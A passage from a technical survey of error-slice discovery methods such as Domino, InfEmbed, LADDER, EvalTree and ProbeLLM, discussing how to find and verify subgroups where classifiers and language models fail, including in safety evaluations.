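The dot means multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results. The error is the correct answer minus the predicted probabilities. With two classes, a model that gives the correct class a probability of only 10% has errors of 0.9 and −0.9, so the first factor is 1.62 for two such mistakes in the same direction and −1.62 for two in opposite directions. It is 0.09 for one such mistake paired with a correct prediction made with 95% confidence. Because the error multiplies the similarity instead of being added as one more number, the activations can't outweigh it, and the user doesn't have to set a weight like γ. However, InfEmbed needs access to the model's internals, like RACC in the previous section, and it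 also needs the training data.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) argues that descriptions from a separate model such as CLIP may not reflect the real cause of an error. Its method works on concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then use only those to predict the class, such as melanoma. The method selects the concepts that most affect the model's wrong predictions and clusters the misclassified examples by the model's scores for those concepts. It describes each slice by the concepts that most affect which examples belong to it. Ordinary language models have no such layer of named concepts. Also, because the method clusters only errors, a large cluster may simply reflect a common kind of example, so the evaluator has to count the correct predictions of the same kind to get an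 error rate.

| Method | Two examples are similar if | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | their content, labels and predictions match | an embedding model and the test results |
| GEORGE | they share a class and the classifier represents them alike | the classifier's activations |
| Spotlight | they lie in one region with a high loss | activations or other embeddings, and losses |
| PlaneSpot | they lie close together in two dimensions | a two-dimensional representation |
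| Manifold compactness | they belong to one compact group with a high loss | embeddings and losses |
| InfEmbed | the same training examples affect them | training data and model parameters |
| CB-SLICE | the model makes the same mistakes about concepts | a concept bottleneck model |

### General embeddings or the model's own activations

GEORGE and Spotlight rely on the tested model's activations, whereas Domino uses an outside embedding model. To compare these, Eyuboglu and colleagues kept Domino's clustering step and changed only the embedding. They measured precision at 10, the share of a cluster's ten strongest members that belong to the planted slice. On classifiers trained to fail on certain photographs, CLIP, which was trained on images with captions, and BiT, which was trained on images without them, both scored almost 15 percentage points higher than the classifiers' own activations.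 CLIP beat BiT, by nine points, only when the researchers simulated the predictions instead of training a classifier. On trained classifiers, the benefit therefore came mainly from using a general embedding, and learning from captions added nothing measurable.

The gap was much smaller when the classifier had learned to rely on a misleading clue, such as the chest drain in the X-ray example. This fits Sohoni and colleagues' argument, because a classifier that relies on a clue has to represent it. When a classifier fails because its training data had too few examples of some group, it may represent that group only weakly. So an evaluator who suspects a misleading clue has more reason to look at the model's activations than one looking for an unfamiliar kind of input.

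### Finding where two language models differ

A classifier's prediction is either right or wrong, but a language model's text has no single correct version. Tjuatja and Neubig's method, BehaviorBox, avoids this problem by comparing two models. It records the probability each model gives to every word in ordinary text, then combines the two probabilities with a 768-number embedding of the word in its context, giving 770 numbers per word.

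BehaviorBox trains a sparse autoencoder instead of forming clusters. This is a neural network that rewrites each list of numbers as a combination of a few features from a large set. The set has 3,000 features, of which about 50 are active for a typical word. A word can have several features at once, whereas k-means would put it in a single cluster. BehaviorBox keeps the features on which the two models' probabilities clearly differ. A language model then labels each of these features, and the researchers check the labels.

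Like the loss in a plain embedding, the two probabilities risked having too little influence on the groups, so Tjuatja and Neubig increased their weight to 70% of the total magnitude. At 90%, about 60% of the features never became active, and many features grouped words by the probability gap alone, regardless of meaning. As with Domino's γ, more weight on the results made the groups less coherent.

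The experiments used about 80 million words from web pages, books, code and other sources. Comparing Llama 2 7B with its chat version produced 26 features, and the chat version did better on 17 of them, including "were" after "if you" and exclamation marks after emotional statements. Yet the chat version was much worse at predicting text overall, with a perplexity of 13.9 compared with 9.9 (lower is better). Comparisons between Llama and OLMo models of the same size produced the most features, although the models' perplexities were almost equal.

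Some of the differences also appeared in text that the models wrote themselves. Tjuatja and Neubig picked eight strings, such as commas and quotation marks, predicted which of two models would produce each one more often, and counted them in 500 texts from each model. Six of the predictions held up statistically. Many of the features are trivial, though, such as tabs between lines of dialogue, so this kind of search can find real, coherent differences that nobody needs to fix. Repeating the training with different random starting values also gave partly different features, so a feature's absence from one run isn't evidence that the models behave alike.

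An evaluator could adapt BehaviorBox to safety by replacing the word probabilities with the rates at which an old and a new model respond unsafely to each prompt. Tjuatja and Neubig did not test this.

### Asking a person about a few examples

Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, let a person guide the search. The person first marks a few examples as inside or outside a slice. A small classifier learns from these and selects another example for the person to mark, and this repeats until the person has marked a set number of examples. The classifier can then sort the remaining examples the same way.

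The experiments used online comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, which has labels for the identities that comments mention, such as "female" and "christian", and for reactions, such as "disagree" and "sad". Zhang and colleagues represented each comment in two ways: by raw activations from the second-to-last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and by features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from the last layer. They also compared two classifiers, a small neural network and a support vector machine, which separates two groups with a straight boundary.

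A few hundred labels were enough to detect the identity slices with high accuracy, but on the "disagree" and "sad" slices the classifier barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. Comments about women or Christians tend to share certain words, whereas people can disagree with comments on any subject. The table gives the best results on the "disagree" slice.

| Representation | Classifier | Best accuracy | Labels used |
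|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 of 12,504 |
| Raw activations | Support vector machine | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| Autoencoder features | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 of 12,416 |
| Autoencoder features | Support vector machine | 83.0% | 1,000 |

Neither representation was consistently better. Raw activations gave the best result but needed careful tuning of the neural network, while the autoencoder features helped the simpler classifier and made its training more stable. Asking about the comments the classifier was least certain of worked better than asking about a varied or random selection.

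The 85.8% is hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues do not report what share of the comments belong to the slice. If 80% were outside it, a classifier that always answered "outside" would be 80% accurate without finding any members. They also report the highest test accuracy that each set-up reached, which tends to overstate performance. And since the slices came from existing labels, the experiment shows how easily a classifier can learn a group that a person already recognises, which is a simpler task than finding an unknown one.

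In a safety evaluation, a slice defined by a topic such as privacy resembles the identity slices, because the wording reveals the topic. A slice such as "requests whose harmful purpose emerges only gradually" is closer to the reaction slices and would probably need many more labels.

### Prompts, responses or both

A safety transcript contains at least a prompt and a response, and the evaluator has to decide which to embed. Prompts are usually the best starting point, because the clusters then correspond to kinds of request. The evaluator can write more requests of the same kind and check whether the model fails again.

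Clusters of responses are likely to reflect the outcome instead. Refusals are worded similarly whatever the topic, so the clusters would mainly separate refusals from answers, which the judge's labels already do. But the clusters can help to check the judge. If a cluster of refusals contains several responses that the judge marked as unsafe, someone should read them.

Embedding the whole transcript as one text gives the longer part more influence. With a prompt of 20 words and a response of 600, the prompt makes up 3% of the text. An evaluator who wants the clusters to reflect both can embed them separately, scale the two vectors to equal length and choose how much weight to give each, as Rao and colleagues do with text and predictions.

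Another option is to use the tested model's activations at the end of the prompt, if they are available. Sohoni and colleagues' argument applies only partly to these, because the first word of the response depends on the last layer's activations at that position, but later words also depend on activations from earlier positions and other layers. A slice on which the model begins its answer normally and becomes harmful later might therefore leave no clear trace in the end-of-prompt activations.

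### When the embedding sorts by language

Embeddings of multilingual data may separate languages more strongly than topics. In the Amazon experiment, d'Eon and colleagues used a review classifier trained only on English, and the first spotlight picked out the Spanish reviews, which the classifier consistently labelled as negative. The separation was useful there because language caused the errors, but it can hide a slice that depends on both language and topic.

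The 800 prompts from the previous section vary in language, harm category and framing. The model responds unsafely to 2% of them, except for Swahili prompts about privacy, where the rate is 18% for direct requests and 22% for role-play. Suppose that each prompt's embedding has one number for each attribute, with some gap between the numbers for that attribute's two values. If the evaluator runs k-means with four clusters, the best solution splits the prompts by the two attributes with the widest gaps and ignores the third.

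| Embedding | Language gap | Category gap | Framing gap | The four clusters combine | Highest unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts by language | 4 | 1 | 2 | language and framing | 12% |
| Sorts by topic | 1 | 4 | 2 | category and framing | 12% |
| Balances both | 3 | 3 | 1 | language and category | 20% |

With the first embedding, the two Swahili clusters have rates of 10% and 12% and both English clusters have 2%, so the evaluator would conclude that the model has a general problem with Swahili. With the second, the privacy clusters have rates of 10% and 12%, which suggests a problem with privacy in both languages. Only the balanced embedding reveals the actual slice, although the prompts, responses and algorithm are the same each time.

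Eight clusters would separate all the combinations with any of the three embeddings, but only because the example has three attributes. Real prompts also differ in length, tone and many details of subject, and k-means may use the extra clusters to separate prompts by those differences.

Evaluators usually know the language of each prompt, so they don't need the embedding to find it. They can choose an embedding that sorts by topic and then split each cluster by the recorded language. In the example, the privacy clusters would separate into 2% for English and 18% or 22% for Swahili. If the only available embedding sorts by language, giving more weight to the judge's labels can help. A cluster of all the unsafe responses to Swahili prompts would have 44 members, and a reader would notice that 40 of them are about privacy.

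### When failures are too rare

Clustering also needs enough failures in the same cluster. Splitting 5,000 prompts into 25 clusters, the number used in Domino, gives an average of 200 per cluster. If a cell of 50 prompts with an unsafe rate of 10% shares a cluster with 150 prompts at 2%, the cluster will contain about eight unsafe responses, a rate of 4%. Using more clusters reduces this dilution but leaves fewer examples in each. Eyuboglu and colleagues likewise found that slices caused by rarity were generally harder to recover than those caused by misleading correlations or wrong labels.

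Running each prompt several times gives the clustering more information about that prompt. A prompt with a 10% chance of an unsafe response looks safe in 90% of single runs, but 20 runs would produce at least one unsafe response 88% of the time. If the model's probabilities are available, the evaluator can also record how likely the model was to refuse. Two refused prompts would then count as different if the model was almost certain to refuse one but might easily have answered the other.

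## How do language models propose and test candidate slices?

Clustering returns groups of examples without names, and Domino can name a group only with a phrase from a list prepared in advance. A language model can write the description itself. Newer methods use one in a loop:

1. A language model, the proposer, reads failures, other examples or just a description of the task.
2. It states a candidate slice in words, such as "requests in Swahili about someone's medical records".
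3. A tagger, which may be another language model, picks out the existing examples that fit the description, or a generator writes new ones.
4. The evaluator scores the tested model on those examples. Some methods then use the scores to choose what to propose next.

A description in words can cover properties that no one has recorded, including relations between objects. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) shows this with artificial images of a yellow box and a red box. In one class the yellow box was always on the left, and in the other the positions were random. The classifier learned to rely on the position and did badly on test images without that pattern. A list of the objects would be the same for both classes, but the captions mentioned the positions, and a language model used them to identify the cause.

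### LADDER: hypotheses from sentences

LADDER searches for error slices in image classifiers, using GPT-4o to propose candidates from text alone. For each class, it subtracts the average embedding of the misclassified images from that of the correctly classified ones. The difference points towards features that the correctly classified images have and the misclassified ones lack. LADDER then searches a collection of captions or radiology reports for the 100 or 200 sentences closest to this difference.

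GPT-4o uses these sentences to generate hypotheses about which attributes the classifier relies on. For each hypothesis, it writes several test sentences that describe the attribute in different contexts. LADDER compares every image with the average embedding of the test sentences and treats images below a similarity threshold as lacking the attribute. If the error rate on these images exceeds that of the whole class by at least 10%, they form an error slice.

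In the earlier chest X-ray example, GPT-4o proposed the chest drain as one of the attributes. The classifier correctly identified roughly 98% of the patients with a collapsed lung who had a drain, but only 31% of those who didn't. On medical images, LADDER's precision at 10 was about 50% higher than that of Domino and another clustering method.

Ghosh and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the recorded data about each mammogram, such as the patient's age and the type of view. This revealed a 19.5-point accuracy gap between patients aged 70 or over and younger ones. They checked this result against the recorded ages, so it doesn't depend on a similarity threshold.

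LADDER can propose only what its sentences mention. If no radiology report mentioned drains, GPT-4o would have no evidence from the text that drains matter. A safety evaluation avoids this problem because its prompts are already text and the proposer can read them directly.

### HiBug2: attributes first, errors later

*HiBug2* uses GPT to create the attributes for a search like those in the section on known attributes. GPT lists the differences between pairs of images and suggests what could make the task difficult, such as features that make two similar classes hard to tell apart. The attributes cover the main object, the background and the whole image, such as its sharpness. GPT then writes a set of possible values for each attribute and tags every image.

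The program then lists all combinations of attributes that contain at least ten images and drops those on which the model does better than on a broader slice. With four attributes per slice, shortcuts such as skipping small combinations made the search 510 times faster than checking each combination against all the images.

An error slice is one where the model scores at least 0.2 below its overall score, on a scale from 0 to 1. With three attributes per slice, the search found 1,086 error slices for a standard classifier of five kinds of bear and 11,357 for a small model that estimates people's poses. Nobody could examine that many, and because slices in a lattice overlap, the counts are a poor guide to the number of separate problems.

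The paper argues that a few wrong tags hardly affect a slice's average. That is true of large slices, but in a slice of ten images one wrong tag can change the accuracy by 10 points, half the gap required for an error slice.

A repair experiment gives better evidence that the slices are useful. Adding about 500 training images from the worst slices raised the bear classifier's accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%, while adding the same number of random images raised it to 81.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from more data, and choosing the images by slice added 2.2 points.

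### EvalTree: a score at every node

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes a benchmark and a language model's result on each question, and produces a list of the model's weaknesses, described in words. On a set of competition maths problems, for example, GPT-4o mini was right on 75.1% of problems that involved counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that involved analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

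EvalTree builds a tree in four stages. A language model first writes a short description of the capability that each question requires, and an embedding model turns these descriptions into lists of numbers. K-means then divides the questions into groups and keeps dividing each group until it reaches single questions. At each split, the software tries different numbers of clusters and keeps the one that separates the groups best. Finally, a language model summarises the descriptions under each node, working from the bottom of the tree to the top.

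EvalTree searches for weaknesses from the top of the tree down. At each node, a binomial test checks whether accuracy is significantly below a threshold, τ, that the user sets. EvalTree reports the node only if all its sufficiently large children also fall significantly below τ. Otherwise it moves down to the children, so that a broad label such as "algebra" doesn't hide a problem with abstract algebra alone. EvalTree doesn't correct the tests for the number of nodes, and Zeng and colleagues leave the user to allow for this when choosing τ.

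In the earlier set of 800 prompts, the subgroup EvalTree reports depends on what the descriptions mention. Suppose the evaluator counts a safe response as correct and sets τ at 95%. If the descriptions mention harm category and framing but not language, the privacy node has a safe rate of 89%, and its children, direct requests and role-play, have 90% and 88%. All three are significantly below 95%, so EvalTree reports "privacy". If the descriptions mention language instead of framing, the children of "privacy" are English at 98% and Swahili at 80%, and EvalTree reports only the Swahili prompts. The language model is instructed to leave out a question's specific content, so an evaluator would have to make sure the descriptions mention each prompt's language.

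Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with TextDiff and QualEval. In TextDiff, a language model reads a sample of failures and successes and suggests what distinguishes them. QualEval sorts the questions into a single-level list of capabilities. In simulated results with ten planted weaknesses, EvalTree matched the planted questions better than either alternative for most lengths of the weakness list. Finding 20 weaknesses on the maths benchmark cost about 20 times as much in language model use with TextDiff as with EvalTree, and about eight times as much with QualEval.

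EvalTree ranked 64 models at each node using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. At a node about ethical and sensitive communication, the small models Zephyr 7B and Alpaca 13B ranked far above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The researchers read the requests and discovered that GPT-4's apparent weakness was a spurious slice. Many requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused, so the ranking rewarded unsafe answers.

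### AutoBencher and ProbeLLM: writing new tests

LADDER, HiBug2 and EvalTree mainly search existing examples. *AutoBencher* (2024) instead treats benchmark creation as an optimisation problem and searches for topics on which models do badly. In its safety setting, it found a few sets of harmful prompts that existing models failed to handle safely, including one presented as philosophical discussion. The paper warns that generated questions can lead to odd or insignificant results, and recommends that users check them by hand before drawing conclusions.

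*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, to decide which question to write next. The search starts with questions from an existing benchmark. Each node holds a question that the tested model has already answered, a reference answer, and whether the model was right.

The search has two branches. The "macro" branch looks for new subjects by clustering the questions asked so far, showing the generator one from each cluster, and requesting a question on a different topic. The "micro" branch makes small changes to an existing question, such as replacing a name. The generator can run Python code and search the web to work out the correct answer.

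To choose between nodes, and also between the two branches, ProbeLLM calculates a score:

score = failures / tests + β × √(log(tests under the parent) / tests)

Here "tests" means the number of new questions written from that node or its descendants. The first term favours nodes that have produced many failures, and the second favours nodes that the search has rarely tried. Suppose β is 1, node A has six failures in ten tests, and node B has one failure in two tests. With 12 tests under their parent, A scores 1.10 and B scores 1.61, so the search tries B. If B later reaches ten tests with only two failures, A scores 1.15 and B scores 0.75, so the search returns to A.

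After the search collects failures, GPT-5.2 describes how each wrong answer differs from the correct one. ProbeLLM embeds each question together with this description, so that failures can group by type of mistake as well as by subject. A clustering algorithm forms the groups and leaves out isolated failures. For each larger group, a language model then reads a few typical failures and some at the edge of the group, each paired with a similar question that the tested model answered correctly. It uses these pairs to describe where the problem stops, and the result is called a failure mode.

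Huang and colleagues tested 12 models with 100 new questions for each of five benchmarks. Failure rates ranged from 31% to 90%. For DeepSeek V3.2, ProbeLLM found ten groups of failures, compared with four in the existing benchmarks. But 32% to 50% of the failures, depending on the model, did not fit any group.

The answer key also contained errors. Human reviewers judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct, so about 6% were wrong. A model that answered those questions correctly would be marked as failing, which could account for up to a fifth of the failures at the overall failure rate of 31%.

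ProbeLLM's experiments cover only questions with a checkable answer, and Huang and colleagues leave open-ended responses to future work. A safety version would depend on a judge model instead of a reference answer. The search would then move towards any kind of prompt where the judge wrongly marks responses as unsafe, as well as towards real failures.

### Does the description fit the examples?

A description of a slice can be wrong about the examples it is supposed to summarise. Some errors are obvious, as in "a photo of setup by banana", a description from earlier work that the *HiBug2* paper cites. A wrong description that sounds plausible is more dangerous, because readers have no reason to doubt it.

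Suppose a cluster contains 50 prompts, of which 15 drew unsafe responses, and a language model describes it as "questions about medical privacy". The evaluator then uses a tagger to check all 5,000 prompts against this description. Of the 120 prompts that fit, 35 are in the cluster and 12 drew unsafe responses. The unsafe rate is therefore 30% in the cluster but 10% among questions about medical privacy. Anyone who fixed the tested model's answers about medical privacy would miss whatever the other failures in the cluster have in common.

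As with Domino's clusters, the evaluator should therefore measure the failure rate on every example that fits the description. Zeng and colleagues compared methods this way. They discarded each method's own grouping, had a language model decide which test questions matched each description, and measured accuracy on those questions. EvalTree's descriptions picked out the questions with the lowest accuracy.

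This check depends on the tagger. If it handles Swahili poorly, it may miss the prompts that cause the problem, so a person who reads the language should label a sample. A description that fits may still not name the cause, as Konforti and colleagues warned about descriptions from separate models. In LADDER's bird experiment, the classifier correctly classified 97.3% of flying waterbirds and 68.6% of other waterbirds. That difference alone does not show whether the classifier relies on flight or on something that usually appears with it, such as the background.

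### When the proposer has seen the errors

A proposer that reads failures looks for what they have in common, and they will usually share something by chance. In the grid of 100 cells, for example, about eight cells had an unsafe rate of at least 6% by chance when the true rate was 2% everywhere. The proposer could describe any of these cells convincingly, and checking the description against the same results would seem to confirm it.

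An evaluator who searches a lattice of slices can count the slices tested and correct for that number. But nobody knows how many properties a language model considered before it named one, so the evaluator needs to test the proposed slice on results withheld from the model.

Repantis and colleagues require, in their checking procedure JANUS, that any errors used to propose a slice come from outside both the examples that select the candidates and the holdout set that confirms them. An evaluator who lets a language model read failures therefore has to divide the data into three parts instead of two.

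How strictly the rule applies depends on what information the proposer is given. LADDER selects its sentences by comparing right and wrong answers, so its hypotheses must be tested on fresh images. EvalTree gives its language model the questions but not the results, so the descriptions can't be fitted to the errors. But the choice of which nodes to report does use the results, so Zeng and colleagues placed separate test questions in the finished tree. Accuracy on the questions assigned to weak nodes was generally below τ, as expected. ProbeLLM's failure modes and CB-SLICE's clusters contain only failures, so a failure rate can't be calculated from their members.

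A language model can also propose useful slices without seeing any errors. In one experiment, *HiBug2* gave GPT only the attributes, their possible values and instructions about what tends to make the task difficult. Average performance on the slices GPT suggested was 18% below the overall level for image classification and object detection, and 27% below for pose estimation.

### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

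ProbeLLM asks more questions where the model has already failed, so the failure rate it reports depends on the search as well as the model. On four of the five benchmarks, the rate rose as the search went deeper. The rate also depended on which model wrote the questions. Averaged over four benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 31% of the questions when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 56% when Llama 3.3 70B did. On programming tasks, the two rates were 20% and 71%. Llama's questions may have exposed more weaknesses, or more of them may have had wrong reference answers.

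The failure rate among the tests a search runs can be far from the model's failure rate in use. Suppose a search runs 1,000 tests on a model, 800 of them on the kind of request where it finds the most failures.

| Kind of request | Share of real use | Unsafe rate | Tests in the search | Expected unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, in Swahili | 0.5% | 20% | 800 | 160 |
| Privacy, in other languages | 2.5% | 2% | 100 | 2 |
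| Everything else | 97% | 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 |

The search would find about 162 unsafe responses, a rate of 16%. In real use, the rate is 0.5% × 20% + 2.5% × 2% + 97% × 0.1%, or about 0.25%. The search's rate is about 65 times too high.

It can also rank two models in the wrong order. If a second model responded unsafely to 1% of every kind of request, the search would have no especially weak group to focus on, and 1,000 tests would produce about ten unsafe responses. The second model would look 16 times safer than the first, although it would give four times as many unsafe responses in use. But for people who ask about privacy in Swahili, the first model is 20 times worse.

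A random sample of real requests would estimate the overall rate correctly but would be a poor way to find the slice. Among 1,000 such requests, the first model would give two or three unsafe responses, and only about one would concern privacy in Swahili.

An evaluator can use both approaches in turn, first searching for a suspicious kind of request and then measuring the unsafe rate on new prompts of that kind. The evaluator chooses these prompts to resemble what users ask, without regard to earlier failures. ProbeLLM's own variations would be unsuitable for this measurement because they stay close to questions the search selected because the model failed on them.

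The last figure needed is the slice's share of real use, which developers can measure more easily than outsiders. Zeng and colleagues mention Clio, an internal Anthropic system that uses Claude to arrange conversations in a tree by attributes such as topic. If such a system showed that 0.5% of conversations were Swahili requests about privacy, a measured unsafe rate of 20% on that slice would mean that the model responds unsafely to these requests in 0.1% of all conversations. In the example, that is about 40% of the model's unsafe responses.

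## How many of the real slices do these methods find?

Researchers measure recall by planting error slices and counting how many a search recovers. In the first large test, Eyuboglu and colleagues reported that Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Recall in later tests has ranged from 9% to 91%. Much of that spread comes from how the researchers planted the slices and what they counted as a success, so no single figure describes the recall of slice discovery in general.

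### Three ways to plant a slice

Each of the 1,235 settings in Domino's test consists of a dataset, a classifier trained on it, and a record of which examples belong to the planted slice. Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed failures that other researchers had reported and built the settings to imitate three common causes.

A rare slice is a subgroup that makes up only 1% to 10% of its class in the training data. Speech recognition systems, for example, make more errors with African American speakers, who are under-represented in their training recordings. For a correlated slice, the researchers select examples so that the right answer tends to occur with an irrelevant feature. If most photographs of birds also show sky, for instance, the classifier then labels photographs of empty sky as containing birds. For a mislabelled slice, they mislabel 1% to 30% of a subgroup. They keep a setting only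 if the classifier's accuracy is at least 10 percentage points lower inside the slice than outside it.

| Data | Rare | Correlated | Mislabelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 |
| Recordings of brain activity | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| All | 202 | 706 | 327 | 1,235 |

The 36% figure mostly reflects photographs and correlated slices, which make up 80% and 57% of the settings. Finding correlated slices may not require clustering. On photographs, a simple baseline that sorts examples by correct answer and prediction did better on these slices than Domino's mixture model. If a classifier treats sky as a sign of birds, most of its false alarms will be photographs of sky without birds, so a list of its false alarms nearly matches the slice. If a safety evaluator sends only harmful prompts, this baseline would produce just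 two groups, the safe responses and the unsafe ones.

The 36% could be too low, because a trained classifier may have real error slices that nobody planted, and a method gets no credit for finding them. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also simulated classifiers that were right 40% of the time in the planted slice and 75% or 80% of the time elsewhere, with the other errors scattered at random. Methods often scored higher on these. But the scoring is generous, because it uses the best match for each planted slice among all the clusters a method returns, and only someone who already knew the planted slice could pick out that match.

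Finding the cluster is also easier than naming it. On photographs, Domino ranked the slice's exact name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases for 35% of rare slices, 41% of correlated slices and 39% of mislabelled slices. It ranked one of these in the top ten for 57%, 55% and 49%, respectively.

### When ten correct examples are not enough

Many of these tests use precision at 10, which checks only whether a cluster's ten strongest members belong to the planted slice. It reveals neither how much of the slice the cluster contains nor what else is in the cluster. Suppose an evaluator plants a slice of 200 prompts and three methods each return one cluster whose ten strongest members all belong to it:

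| Method | Prompts in the cluster | Of these, in the planted slice | Precision at 10 | Share of the cluster in the slice | Share of the slice in the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| B | 600 | 180 | 100% | 30% | 90% |
| C | 200 | 180 | 100% | 90% | 90% |

Only method C recovered the slice in a useful form. Method A might lead the evaluator to think the problem is much narrower than it is, and most of method B's cluster is unrelated to the problem.

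Konforti and colleagues add a second score, the matched-group frequency. They match each planted slice to the cluster with the highest precision at 10 and then look at the whole cluster:

matched-group frequency = examples in both the cluster and the planted slice / examples in the cluster

This is the fifth column of the table, so it shows a weakness in method B but not in method A. The difference mattered for Domino on one dataset of bird photographs, where its precision at 10 was 53% but only 5% of the examples in the matched clusters belonged to the planted slices.

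Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that their score may favour small clusters. They prefer it to a score for completeness because a broad planted slice can contain several separate failures. For example, a classifier might fail on young men with blond hair for one reason and on blond men with rosy cheeks for another. Their priority is sensible for someone repairing a model, but their score doesn't measure how much of each planted slice the methods found. That would require dividing the same overlap by the size of the planted slice.

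### SpotCheck: misses and false alarms together

A method can raise its recall by returning more slices, so a fair test also has to count the returned slices that aren't real. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* does this with SpotCheck, which uses artificial images of simple shapes and classifiers trained to detect whether an image contains a square. To plant a slice, the researchers choose a combination of features, such as a square together with a circle, and mislabel every training image that has it. The resulting classifiers were right on about 99% of the images outside the planted slices and on almost none of those inside. Because the researchers control every feature of the images, they know there are no other error slices.

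SpotCheck scores a list of reported slices in three steps:

1. A reported slice belongs to a planted one if at least 80% of its examples come from that planted slice.
2. A method has found a planted slice if the reported slices that belong to it together contain at least 80% of its examples.
3. The discovery rate is the share of planted slices found, and the false discovery rate is the share of reported slices that belong to no planted slice.

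In the earlier example of 800 prompts, suppose the planted slice is the 200 prompts in "Swahili and privacy". A method returns one cluster with all 100 direct requests and another with 90 of the role-play prompts and 10 unrelated ones. Both clusters count as part of the slice, and together they contain 95% of it, so the method has found it. If a method merges two planted slices of equal size into one cluster, only half of the cluster comes from each. SpotCheck then counts two misses and a false discovery. This merging explained a large part of the failures of all four methods in the test.

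The researchers created 100 combinations of dataset and classifier, each with one to three planted slices, and let each method report up to ten slices. They also planted slices in COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, by mislabelling certain training images, such as those of zebras or those of elephants together with people. They lowered both thresholds from 80% to 50% for these photographs. The comparison included Barlow, which fits a decision tree to features from a separate image model.

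| Method | Discovery rate, artificial images | False discovery rate, artificial images | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

Every method found far fewer slices in the photographs than in the artificial images, even though the test was easier to pass. Nobody could calculate a false discovery rate for the photographs, because the classifiers probably had other, unknown error slices. The low false discovery rates on the artificial images also call for some caution, because they leave out the cases in which a method found nothing. These classifiers also made almost no mistakes outside the planted slices, so there were few stray errors that a method could have mistaken for a pattern.

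All four methods found a smaller share of the planted slices, and had higher false discovery rates, when a classifier had two or three slices instead of one. Slices defined by more features are narrower and contain fewer examples, and every method except Spotlight had more trouble with them. Slices that depended on the square's position in the image were harder for every method to find than other slices.

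The results for the number of slices and for narrow slices also held on the photographs. Results from Domino's 1,235 settings could therefore be too optimistic, since each classifier there has only one planted slice, according to the SpotCheck paper.

Spotlight's average discovery rate was also nearly the same at two different minimum sizes, but the choice of size affected whether it found broad or narrow slices. An evaluator who runs a method only once could therefore miss a whole class of slices, and has no direct way to choose the better setting without knowing the real slices.

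### Which methods lead

InfEmbed has the best published results on both of these tests. Wang and colleagues compared it with Domino on the 1,235 settings, and InfEmbed had higher precision in eight of the nine combinations of data and slice type. The exception was mislabelled slices in recordings of brain activity, where Domino scored 90% and InfEmbed 81%. The largest gain was on rare slices in photographs, where InfEmbed scored 65% and Domino 40%. The averages, weighted by the number of settings, are about 61% for InfEmbed and 51% for Domino.

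Wang and colleagues also repeated SpotCheck with a subset of its features. InfEmbed's discovery rate was 91%, compared with 85% for PlaneSpot, but its false discovery rate was 15%, compared with 7%. The paper gives an error of 62 points on that 15%, which is implausibly large for an average of rates between 0 and 100%, so the figure deserves little weight. The comparison does show that a higher discovery rate can come with more false discoveries.

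In the newest comparison, Konforti and colleagues planted two slices in each of four image datasets. For example, the slices were waterbirds on land and landbirds on water in the bird photographs, and men with blond hair and women with heavy makeup in the faces. The digit task asked for the sum of two handwritten digits. The table gives precision at 10 followed by matched-group frequency, both in percent. The first five methods searched the results of an ordinary classifier, while CB-SLICE requires a concept bottleneck model.

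| Method | Birds | Faces | Cats and dogs | Digit sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 53 / 5 | 61 / 49 | 75 / 58 | 44 / 14 |
| GEORGE | 34 / 15 | 55 / 20 | 64 / 26 | 33 / 23 |
| HiBug2 | 25 / 25 | 60 / 58 | 40 / 34 | 55 / 55 |
| Spotlight | 5 / 5 | 25 / 10 | 7 / 11 | 0 / 1 |
| K-means | 5 / 5 | 20 / 20 | 12 / 13 | 5 / 5 |
| CB-SLICE | 83 / 76 | 84 / 66 | 91 / 86 | 100 / 95 |

CB-SLICE also led when all methods searched a concept bottleneck model, apart from one near-tie with GEORGE on the cats and dogs. Part of its advantage probably comes from clustering only the errors, as Konforti and colleagues suggest. In the example of 800 prompts, "Swahili and privacy" makes up 25% of all prompts but 77% of the unsafe responses (40 out of 52). A method that discards the safe responses before clustering therefore gets purer clusters, even if it is no better at clustering.

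Among the methods that work on ordinary classifiers, the best one depends on the metric. Domino has the highest average precision at 10, at 58%, but HiBug2 has the highest average matched-group frequency, at 43% against Domino's 32%. The rankings also change between studies. Spotlight found 79% of the slices in SpotCheck's artificial images but did no better than plain k-means here.

In each of these comparisons, the researchers' own method got the best headline score. Their methods may be better, but researchers also know best how to tune the methods they developed. The comparison by Konforti and colleagues doesn't include InfEmbed or PlaneSpot, so the strongest methods from the different tests have not all been compared on the same data.

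### What people make of the slices

Even a well-recovered slice is of little use if the person looking at it draws the wrong conclusion. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 computer science students and a classifier that recognises objects in COCO photographs. The study used errors that the classifier made naturally, rather than planted ones.

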